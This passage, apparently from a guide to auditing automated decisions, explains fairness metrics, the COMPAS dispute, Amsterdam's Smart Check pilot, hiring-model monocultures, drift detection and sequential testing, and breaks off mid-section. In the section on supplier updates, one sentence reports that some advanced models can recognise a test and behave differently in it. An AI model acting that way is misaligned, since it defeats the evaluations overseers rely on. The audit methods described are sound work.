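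On these estimates, an entitled claimant in group B is 2.6 times as likely to be refused as one in group A, even though the agency passes the four-fifths rule. The table also helps explain the ten-point gap in refusals, which the refusal rates alone could not do. If every decision had been right, the agency would have refused 28.8 per cent of group A and 34.4 per cent of group B. So a little over half of the gap reflects a difference in entitlement, and the rest comes from mistakes.

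### Why the measures conflict

COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, became the standard example of a tool that is fair on one measure and unfair on another. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with the charges they faced over the next two years. The overall error rate was roughly the same for Black and white defendants. However, Black defendants were wrongly labelled high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants, who were more often wrongly labelled low-risk.

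Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed ProPublica's analysis. It argued mainly that a high score meant about the same thing for everyone, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received one were arrested again. Both sides calculated correctly, but ProPublica was comparing false positive rates and Northpointe was in effect comparing false discovery rates.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published the arithmetic behind the dispute in 2017. If *p* is the share of a group who will reoffend, then

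false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

where FDR is the false discovery rate and FNR the false negative rate. If two groups have the same FDR and FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 500 in the first group and 200 in the second will reoffend. In each group, a score flags 80 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 20 per cent of its flags are wrong. In the first group, it flags 400 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the 500 who will not reoffend. In the second, it flags 160 correctly and 40 wrongly, which is 5 per cent of the 800 who will not reoffend. A court could raise the second group's rate to 20 per cent by wrongly flagging another 120 people, but then half the flags in that group would be wrong.

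The conflict between these error rates disappears if both groups reoffend at the same rate, or if the score never flags anyone wrongly. Equal selection rates are even harder to reconcile with accuracy. If 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other reoffend, even a perfect score would flag the two groups at those different rates.

The formula applies to whatever label the analyst chooses. In the COMPAS data the label is arrest, so *p* is a rate of arrest, not a rate of crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, then some of the difference between the groups, and some of the conflict, comes from using arrest as the label.

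A supplier may also cite the formula to excuse a larger gap between groups than it can explain. In the benefits example, *p* is the share of claimants who are not entitled, 28.8 per cent in group A and 34.4 per cent in group B. If group B had the same FDR and FNR as group A, its false positive rate under the formula would be 5.1 per cent, against 3.9 per cent for group A. Its estimated rate is 10.3 per cent. Differences in entitlement therefore explain only a small part of the gap, and group B does worse on both measures that ProPublica and Northpointe argued over.

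### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went to great lengths to build a fair model, Smart Check, but stopped using it. The model was meant to select welfare applications that warranted investigation, which caseworkers had been doing themselves. The city hoped to investigate fewer applications, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. A flagged application was not automatically rejected, but an investigator could then ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

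*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, follows the Smart Check model from training to pilot. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to show people how each input affects the score. Its 15 inputs did not include gender or ethnic background, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on past investigations. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, although in ordinary work they flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

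The first version of the model had these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags as a share of flags) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share (wrong flags as a share of all applicants) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

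The measures conflict here, as they did in the COMPAS dispute. Non-Dutch applicants do worse on three measures, but anyone who looked only at the false discovery rate would conclude that the model was biased against Dutch people. The measures diverge because *p*, the proportion of applicants labelled "worth investigating", differs between the groups. The figures imply that it was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others.

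The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, which each group should bear equally, and it rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure to be mostly about efficiency. This reasoning is sensible, but the false positive share divides by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating. If both groups had a false positive share of 15 per cent, an applicant who did not need investigating would have a 28 per cent chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 37 per cent chance if non-Dutch. The false positive rate would have matched the city's stated concern more closely.

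To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

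The city then *reweighted* the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the retrained model had almost equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and this gap also widened because the city had corrected only for nationality.

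When *p* differs between groups, the measures cannot all be equal, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Reweighting had little chance of doing this because it adds no information about applicants. Lighthouse Reports go further than the formula when they describe such trade-offs as a mathematical certainty, in which any gain on one definition of fairness brings a loss on another.

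In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. Investigations mostly increased, and the chance that one was warranted barely changed. The threshold was probably too low, because the model had learned from data in which half the cases needed investigating, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot lasted only a few months, or the correction may have fitted the older applications too closely. The city also couldn't compare the model's results with caseworkers' decisions from the same months, because the model had replaced their screening entirely.

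Published accounts give different dates for the end of the project. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's public Algorithm Register gives September 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, the city announced the decision to end the project in late November 2023. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, also by Lighthouse Reports, states that the city shelved the project altogether in the autumn of 2024. These could be separate steps in winding it down. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it omits the pilot's results.

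Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the reporters, so they sent the city their tests, and officials ran them and returned totals. The city could have sent false numbers, though the reporters saw no sign of this. A more concrete problem is that officials could not recreate their own split between training and test data, and their figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain. Both sets of figures showed the same overall pattern, so the reversal is credible, but the exact percentages are less certain.

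### Four million job applications

Amsterdam had one model and one kind of decision. A supplier that serves many organisations can look fair across all its customers combined while its models disadvantage a group at some of them. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a summary by researchers of their own work, illustrates this with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

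Suppose that 100 Black people and 100 white people apply for each job. The tool recommends 80 per cent of the Black applicants and 60 per cent of the white applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 per cent and 50 per cent for the finance job. When the two jobs are pooled, both groups have a selection rate of 55 per cent, so the ratio is 1, although it is 0.6 for the finance job.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in real decisions by pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database, then used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people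 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8, and the company's researchers had earlier reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.62 per cent) showed adverse impact against them. These positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

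The figure of 82 positions is corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction it would be 136, or 17.6 per cent, but some of those would be due to chance. The models had no access to names or race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one before use. In an interview quoted in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but points out that the study contains no causal evidence.

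These are selection rates, so they have the same limitation as the agency's 0.86. Nobody knows which applicants would have done the job well, so Bommasani and colleagues could not calculate a false positive rate for any position. They also did not see whom the employers hired, though they argue that applicants without a recommendation were very likely to be rejected. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the screening and see how they fare, which would supply the missing evidence about job performance.

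The benefits agency uses one network across many offices and types of disability. Its overall ratio could be 0.86 even if the ratio at one office were 0.6, so it should calculate the ratio separately for each office and each type of disability. This takes little extra work because the agency already holds every decision. Splitting the audit the same way would be expensive, but the agency could audit extra files from the offices where the decisions look unusual.

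### Rejection by every employer

Comparing groups one employer at a time misses the harm done when several employers wrongly reject the same people. Suppose two employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of suitable people who apply to both are rejected twice. If both employers use the same model and so make the same mistakes, 10 per cent are rejected twice, although each employer's error rate is the same as before.

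Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that more than one employer used. Different models from the same company also tended to reject the same people, partly because pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for up to 330 days. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendations. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4 per cent, or about twenty people, received none. Both rates are higher than independent decisions would produce, although the second comes from a small sample.

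The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every firm was about what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess in their own data may be specific to screening by a single supplier. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed the fictional applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and employers who judged them well would often reject the same people even if they decided separately. Without a measure of applicants' ability, the researchers cannot distinguish shared mistakes from shared good judgement.

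The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, with usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person, but an applicant can't apply for every position. In a more realistic simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions before the chance of being rejected by all of them fell below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

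### Estimating who belongs to which group

About 60 per cent of the pymetrics applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues excluded them and expect that this understates the total harm, because it leaves out affected applicants and positions where too few applicants had a recorded race. That seems likely for the number of people affected. The percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low if applicants who disclose their race differ from those who don't.

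Employers in the United States may have to keep and report less data on race and sex. National Law Review reports that a separate EEOC proposal would stop requiring employers to keep the data needed to analyze hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) describes another rule, sent to the White House in November, that would abolish the annual report on the race and sex of large employers' workforces.

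An organisation that has no data on which group each person belongs to can estimate it from names and addresses, using census figures on how common each surname or neighbourhood is in each group. This gives a probability for each person, and how an analyst uses these probabilities can greatly change the comparison between groups. Suppose the benefits agency had never asked claimants which group they belong to. For 1,000 of its claimants, names and addresses suggest an 80 per cent chance of belonging to group B, and for another 1,000 a 20 per cent chance. The agency refuses 36 per cent of the first thousand and 30 per cent of the second.

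One method counts each person partly in both groups, so someone with an 80 per cent chance of being in group B counts as 0.8 of a person in group B and 0.2 in group A. This gives refusal rates of 34.8 per cent for group B and 31.2 per cent for group A, a gap of 3.6 points, which is correct if a person's group makes no difference to refusals once her name and address are known. Another method draws a straight line through the two original refusal rates and extends it to people who certainly belong to each group. This gives 38 and 28 per cent, a gap of 10 points, and is correct if name and address make no difference once the group is known. If both make a difference in the same direction, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

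Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) used this reasoning in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The US Internal Revenue Service does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select returns for audit, but the researchers estimated that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the lower figure is a large disparity, so the uncertainty about individuals' race does not undermine the conclusion. The disparity came mainly from a difference in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

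They also simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit among those claimants. Choosing the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Trying to minimise the share of audits that find nothing wrong (a false discovery rate) tended to raise those audit rates. An agency that judges its inspectors by how rarely their inspections find nothing wrong may therefore create a disparity that a different goal would have avoided.

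Such estimates are useful for measuring a gap across many people, but agencies should not use them to decide anything about one person. They also depend on the census figures fitting the people being compared. Disability claimants may differ from their neighbours, so an agency using this method should ask a small random sample of claimants which group they belong to and check the probabilities against their answers.

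### Average errors and borderline cases

Even with perfect group data, a gap in average error rates does not prove that the network applies a stricter standard to one group. Suppose the agency refuses both clear cases, in which 5 per cent of claimants turn out to be entitled, and borderline cases, in which 40 per cent do, whichever group they belong to. If 14 per cent of group A's refusals are borderline and 37 per cent of group B's are, the false discovery rates are about 10 and 18 per cent. The audit found almost exactly this gap, but in this example the network treats claimants with the same chance of entitlement identically. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. It can also hide a stricter threshold, because a group with mostly clear cases can face one and still have an average error rate that looks normal.

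To check whether the network holds one group to a stricter standard, the agency can compare claimants who scored near the threshold, for instance between 0.60 and 0.65. If a much larger share of group B's refusals in that range are wrong, group B is in effect held to a stricter standard, because its refused claimants were more often eligible than group A's with similar scores. The 152 audited refusals from group B include too few in this range to settle the question, so the agency would have to audit more files from it.

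If the rates near the threshold were equal, the agency would still have to ask why group B has so many borderline cases. Claimants in group B might have conditions that are hard to document, or doctors who write shorter reports. The agency might also be losing more of their evidence when its staff turn forms into records. In that case, the network could be scoring every record consistently while the agency still refused about 1,350 entitled people in group B each year, partly because of how it handles their files.

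## Detecting changes over time

The audit's estimate that 12 per cent of refusals are wrong covers one year of decisions. The rate could be higher a year later even if nobody has changed the network. *Drift* is a change over time in the cases, the model, or the relation between the inputs and the target.

### What can change

A change in the mix of applicants can change the overall error rate among refusals, even if the network is as reliable on each type of claim as before. Suppose 20 per cent of the agency's refusals of back pain claims are wrong, against 10 per cent of its other refusals. If back pain claims make up a fifth of all refusals, the overall error rate is 12 per cent. If that share grows to four-fifths, the rate rises to 18 per cent.

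The meaning of an input may also change. If doctors start using a diagnosis code only for severe cases, the same record describes a sicker person than it used to. Similarly, a new law may make a claimant eligible when the same record would once have disqualified her.

The supplier may retrain or replace the model. Staff may also start using the same model differently, for instance if caseworkers who used to read every file begin signing proposed refusals unread. (How often they override the network is one sign of this.)

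The agency can use its saved case records to distinguish some of the possible causes of a rise in its error rate. If it runs last year's inputs through the current network and gets the same scores, the network has not changed. If the error rate is stable within each type of claim, a change in the mix of claims probably caused the overall rise. If neither check explains the rise, someone has to read the files and watch how caseworkers work.

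### Early and late signals

The agency can see some signals on the day it decides claims, such as the distribution of inputs and scores and the share of claims it refuses. It can confirm errors only later, because assessors first have to decide the claims again.

Early signals, such as the refusal rate, can change while the error rate stays the same. If a large employer closes and many of its former workers apply without meeting the conditions, the agency might rightly refuse 36 per cent of claims instead of 30 per cent.

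Wrongful refusals can also rise without any change in the early signals. Suppose legislators relax the rule about how far a claimant can walk, and nobody retrains the network. The same kinds of people apply and get the same scores, and the agency still refuses 30,000 of them. But 1,800 of those refusals, which would have been correct under the old rule, are now wrong. Wrongful refusals rise from 3,600 to 5,400, or from 12 to 18 per cent of all refusals.

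An unusual early signal is therefore a good reason to audit more files, but a normal signal doesn't justify auditing fewer. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should continuously estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, because true outcomes are often late or missing. This is more a research proposal than a finished method, but it fits the agency's situation.

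### The population stability index

Lenders often summarise a change in scores with the *population stability index* (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and compare the share of people in each band now (*a*) with the share in a baseline period (*b*):

PSI = Σ (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* / *b*)

The index is 0 if the shares are identical. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. These cut-offs are unrelated to how much harm a change does. Suppose the agency's scores shift as follows.

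| Score | Share at launch | Share a year later | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 30% | 24% | 0.013 |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 25% | 22% | 0.004 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 15% | 18% | 0.005 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 20% | 24% | 0.007 |
| Above 0.80 | 10% | 12% | 0.004 |

The PSI is about 0.03, which the rule of thumb treats as negligible. Yet the share of claims above the refusal threshold of 0.60 has risen from 30 to 36 per cent, adding 6,000 proposed refusals a year. If instead a fifth of all claimants moved from the lowest band to the next one and nothing else changed, the PSI would be 0.34, a "large" change, but they would all still score well below the threshold.

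The index also depends on how many bands the analyst chooses and how many people are in them. With ten bands, an office that decides 100 claims a month would have an average PSI of about 0.09 from chance alone. Like every early signal, the PSI would not detect the change in the walking rule. It is easy to calculate and can reveal a broken data feed within a day, which is probably the best reason to use it.

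### Testing the same data every week

Confirmed errors are better evidence, but their number varies from sample to sample. If the false discovery rate stays at 12 per cent, a random sample of 50 refusals will contain six wrongful ones on average, but three or ten would not be surprising. Statisticians use a significance test to decide when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. A test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed.

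That figure is for a single test. An agency that repeats the test every week, adding the new files to the old ones, has another chance of a false alarm each time. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the effect in 1969. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces some of their results, and Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives a longer series:

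| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A year of weekly tests on all the files so far has roughly a one in three chance of raising a false alarm, and testing for ever would be certain to raise one. (The chance is lower when an analyst tests a yes-or-no outcome after every pair of cases, because the first few cases cannot reach significance. Ludbrook gives 17 per cent for 50 such tests.) If the agency tested only the latest week's files each time, the tests would share no data, and the chance of a false alarm within a year would rise to about 93 per cent.

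Medical researchers deal with this by making each test stricter. Pocock calculates that someone who plans ten tests should use a level of about 1 per cent for each to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5 per cent. In his example, a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, he supposes that the researchers had planned five analyses. At the fifth, the difference between the treatments would have met the ordinary 5 per cent level but not the required 1.58 per cent, so he calls the result interesting but inconclusive. At the time, 22 of the 38 cancer trials whose organisers answered his question about stopping rules had none.

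Pocock's correction requires researchers to fix the number of tests in advance. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, describes a more flexible method called *alpha spending*, which sets a total allowance for false alarms and uses up part of it at each test. Researchers can then change the number and timing of the tests, as long as they don't base those changes on the results so far. These methods suit a trial that will end, but the agency may use its network for many years, and its managers will want to test more often when the results worry them.

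### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that stays valid however often anyone looks. They use it to check whether a model's average output differs between two groups. An imaginary sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and bets that it does. Before each pair of cases, one from each group, she chooses a stake λ. She then sees the two outputs, *Y*₀ and *Y*₁, and her money is multiplied by

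1 + λ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁)

Her stake can depend on everything she has seen so far but not on the next pair. If the two groups have the same average output, this multiplier averages exactly 1 whatever stake she chooses, so she cannot make money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that someone who starts with 1, plays only fair or unfavourable games and can never go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20.

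The test raises the alarm when the sceptic's money reaches 20. Because the limit on false alarms covers every moment at once, the auditor can check after each case, stop when the budget runs out, or continue for longer than planned. If the groups do differ and the sceptic adjusts her stake to past results, her money tends to grow exponentially. Halving the gap between the groups makes the expected wait for an alarm roughly four times as long.

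Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with more familiar tests on credit, census and insurance data, using models that treated groups unequally. One method ran an ordinary significance test on each new batch of cases, without correcting for the repeated testing. It sometimes found the problem sooner than the betting test, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. Another method made each successive test stricter, and was usually slower than the betting test. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Here even the stricter method sometimes exceeded the false-alarm limit, while the betting test stayed within it.

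The method also works when the auditor samples some kinds of case more often than others, provided the chance of selecting each case is known. Detection then takes longer. The test may also miss a brief gap, because too little evidence may accumulate before the gap closes.

### Fifty refusals a week

Suppose the agency now has its assessors re-decide 50 randomly chosen refusals every week. It wants to know if the false discovery rate has risen from 12 to 18 per cent. It starts with a total of 1 and updates it after each file:

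- if the refusal was wrong, it multiplies the total by 0.18 / 0.12 = 1.5
- if the refusal was correct, it multiplies the total by 0.82 / 0.88 ≈ 0.932

The test keeps a running total that starts at 1. It multiplies the total by 1.5 for each case that counts towards the rate and by 0.932 for each case that doesn't, and it raises the alarm when the total reaches 20. If the rate is still 12 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.12 × 1.5 + 0.88 × 0.932, which is 1 apart from rounding. The total therefore doesn't tend to rise or fall on average, and the chance of ever raising the alarm is at most 1 in 20. If the rate has fallen, the chance is lower still.

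If the rate is 18 per cent, a typical week has nine wrongful refusals and 41 correct ones, which multiplies the total by about 2.1. Over four such weeks, the total rises to 2.1, 4.5, 9.6 and then 20.4, so the alarm takes roughly four weeks, or 200 audits. In that time, the agency would wrongly refuse about 140 more people than it would have at the old rate. By chance, the alarm might come within two weeks, but roughly one time in ten it would take more than eight.

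Smaller rises and rises in rarer kinds of error take much longer to detect, even if the agency adjusts the multipliers for them.

| Rise in the error rate | Approximate number of audits | At 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| From 12% to 18% | 200 | 4 weeks |
| From 12% to 15% | 750 | 15 weeks |
| From 12% to 13% | 6,500 | 2½ years |
| From 1% to 1.5% | 2,700 | Just over a year |

The last row might describe a serious but uncommon mistake, such as refusing people who are terminally ill. Its rate has risen by half, as in the first row, but most files contain no information about it. A rise confined to group B would also be hard to detect, because only about 13 of each week's 50 files come from that group. The agency can audit more files of the kind it is worried about, as long as it draws them at random.

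The multipliers have to suit the size of the rise. If they are chosen to detect a rise to 18 per cent, a rise to only 14 per cent would usually make the total shrink, and the alarm might never sound. Chugg and colleagues avoid guessing the size by using past results to set the stake.

Quiet periods can also delay the alarm. When the rate is 12 per cent, a typical week roughly halves the total. If the rate rose to 18 per cent after ten such weeks, the total would first have to recover, and the alarm would take about 13 weeks instead of four. To prevent this, the agency could divide its starting 1 into 52 equal stakes and begin betting a new one each week, so that earlier losses never affect the newest stake. The chance of a false alarm over the year would still be at most 1 in 20, and a rise would take about nine weeks to detect. A simpler option, used in factory quality control, is to reset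 the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This detects a rise sooner, but the 1 in 20 guarantee no longer holds, and the agency would have to accept occasional false alarms.

The baseline of 12 per cent is also an estimate, with an interval from 9.4 to 14.6 per cent. If the true rate had been 14 per cent all along, the test would have about a 40 per cent chance of eventually raising the alarm. The rate would be above 12 per cent, but it would not have drifted. Before acting on an alarm, the agency should check whether the early files have the same error rate as the recent ones.

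### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model, which warned American hospitals of sepsis, is often cited as a lesson in checking a model after launch. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but it missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders tested it. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. It was a type of logistic regression with fixed coefficients, not a neural network.

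Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model missed cases of sepsis and had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own fact sheet had given figures of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

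The gap may have had causes other than drift. The patients were from a different hospital as well as a later period, and Epic and the researchers disagreed about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis imprecise because it was based on billing codes. Without comparable measurements from the model's first months at the hospital, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from drift.

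Later work pointed to a weakness that could cause drift. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. A model that relies on doctors' suspicions is vulnerable to changes in their habits. If they started waiting for the alert before ordering antibiotics, antibiotic orders would no longer give the model the same information.

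Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The old version kept calculating scores in the background, so they could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version did better at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

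When the threshold at each site was low enough to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or receive far more alerts. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version as of August 2025.

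The comparison may also make the new version look better than it is. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to order both. The overall rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which is reassuring, but different patients could have received the label. The researchers describe this kind of drift as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

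### When the supplier updates a language model

If the agency replaces its network with a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change the model without the agency doing anything. The agency should therefore insist on *version freezing*, in which every request goes to one named version until the agency agrees to switch. Freezing gives the agency time to test a replacement, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. A frozen model also does not keep up with changes in the law or in the people who apply.

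The agency can rerun a fixed set of cases whose correct answers it has already established before it accepts an update. It should run each case several times on the old version first, because a language model may give different answers to the same file. It should compare individual decisions as well as the overall refusal rate. If an update turns 30 of 1,000 cases from grants into refusals and another 30 from refusals into grants, the rate is unchanged, but 60 people would have received a different decision. Someone should read those 60 files. The agency should also rerun the set on a schedule, since the supplier may change filters or other software around a supposedly frozen model.

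The test set can reveal problems only with the kinds of case it contains. Suppose an update causes wrongful refusals for claimants with a condition that affects one in 1,000. A random set of 500 cases has a 61 per cent chance of including nobody with the condition, even though the agency receives 100 such claims a year. The set also cannot show that claimants have changed or that caseworkers have stopped reading the files, and its answers can become outdated when the law changes. If the supplier obtains the cases, it may train the model on them. Some advanced models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

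Running the new version silently on current claims, as the hospitals did with the old sepsis model, avoids some of these problems. The existing version still produces the proposals, while the agency records what the new one would have proposed. Assessors then re-decide a random sample of the claims on which the two disagree. Re-deciding the other claims would not show which version is better, because the two are either both right or both wrong on each of them. The agency still needs the ordinary audit to find the mistakes that both versions make.

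### Outcomes that take years

Some outcomes are not known for years. A bank may have to wait five years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and by then it may have replaced the model twice.

Such data are easy to misread while they are incomplete. Suppose 4 per cent of a bank's loans from 2022 have defaulted, but only 1.5 per cent of its loans from 2025, which are twelve months old. The 2025 borrowers have had less time to default, so the lower figure does not show that the newer model is better. The bank should compare loans of the same age. If only 1 per cent of the 2022 loans had defaulted after twelve months, the 2025 loans are doing worse. Similarly, in cancer trials, where a tumour may take weeks to respond, Pocock suggests allowing every patient the same fixed period, such as three months, before counting the result. He points out that more patients will have joined the trial by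 then. A bank will likewise have made more loans before it learns that the earlier ones were bad.

To get an answer sooner, the bank can look at an early sign, such as a missed payment in the first six months. It can use old loans to check how well this sign predicted default, but the relationship may have changed since. For example, if the bank starts offering payment holidays, borrowers in trouble will miss fewer payments even if just as many eventually default. So the bank still has to follow the loans to the end.

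The benefits agency can audit a claimant's entitlement within weeks, but it must wait five years to learn how her health and income change over that period. By then, the agency may no longer use the version of the network that decided her claim.

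## Learning from human review, complaints and appeals

The agency has to pay for an audit, but it also gets evidence of its mistakes without one, when refused claimants appeal or complain and when caseworkers override proposals that look wrong to them. This evidence is good for finding particular faults, but it does not reliably show how often the agency errs, because the cases are not a random sample.

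| Source | What it counts | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Refusals that claimants contest, and how many of those a tribunal reverses | Refused claimants who give up, reapply, miss the deadline or die, and everyone who wrongly received a grant |
| Complaints | Problems that people notice and report, including delays and rude staff | People who cannot see what went wrong, or who are afraid to complain |
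| Overrides | Proposals that caseworkers reject | Claimants whose caseworker missed the error or had no power to correct it |

### What 1,200 successful appeals reveal

The random audit put the rate of wrongful refusals at 12 per cent, but appeal results can suggest a much higher or lower figure. In one year, 3,000 of the 30,000 refused claimants appeal to a tribunal and 1,200 of them win. A claimants' lawyer might conclude that 40 per cent of refusals, or 12,000 a year, are wrong. The agency's manager might divide the wins by all refusals and report 4 per cent.

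The lawyer's figure is too high because wrongly refused claimants were more likely to appeal. If the tribunal is always right, one in three of the 3,600 wrongly refused claimants appealed, compared with about one in 15 of the 26,400 whom the agency refused correctly. The manager's figure is too low because it treats everyone who did not appeal as correctly refused, although about 2,400 of those 27,000 people were entitled.

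Appeals reveal about a third of the wrongful refusals (27 to 43 per cent, given the audit's margin of error). From appeals alone, we would know only that there were at least 1,200 wrongful refusals and, if the tribunal was right to reject the other 1,800 appeals, at most 28,200.

Auditors look at entitlement on the day of the decision, but a tribunal may also consider later changes where the rules allow it. A claimant may then win because her back has got worse since the decision. If 300 of the 1,200 won for that reason, appeals reveal only a quarter of the wrongful refusals. The agency should record why each appeal succeeded.

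Appeals can also hide a difference between groups. The audit implies about 2,250 wrongful refusals in group A and 1,350 in group B. Suppose 900 of the successful appellants are from group A and 300 from group B, perhaps because fewer people in group B can get legal help. Appeals have then corrected 40 per cent of the errors against group A but only 22 per cent of those against group B. Yet the agency appears to treat the groups alike, because successful appeals make up 4.0 per cent of group A's refusals and 3.9 per cent of group B's. If the supplier retrained the network on appeal results, most of the corrected errors in the training data would come from group A.

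### Whether few appeals mean a sound system

According to the audit, most of the decisions are right, but the manager cannot infer this from the number of appeals, even though 90 per cent of refused claimants accept the decision.

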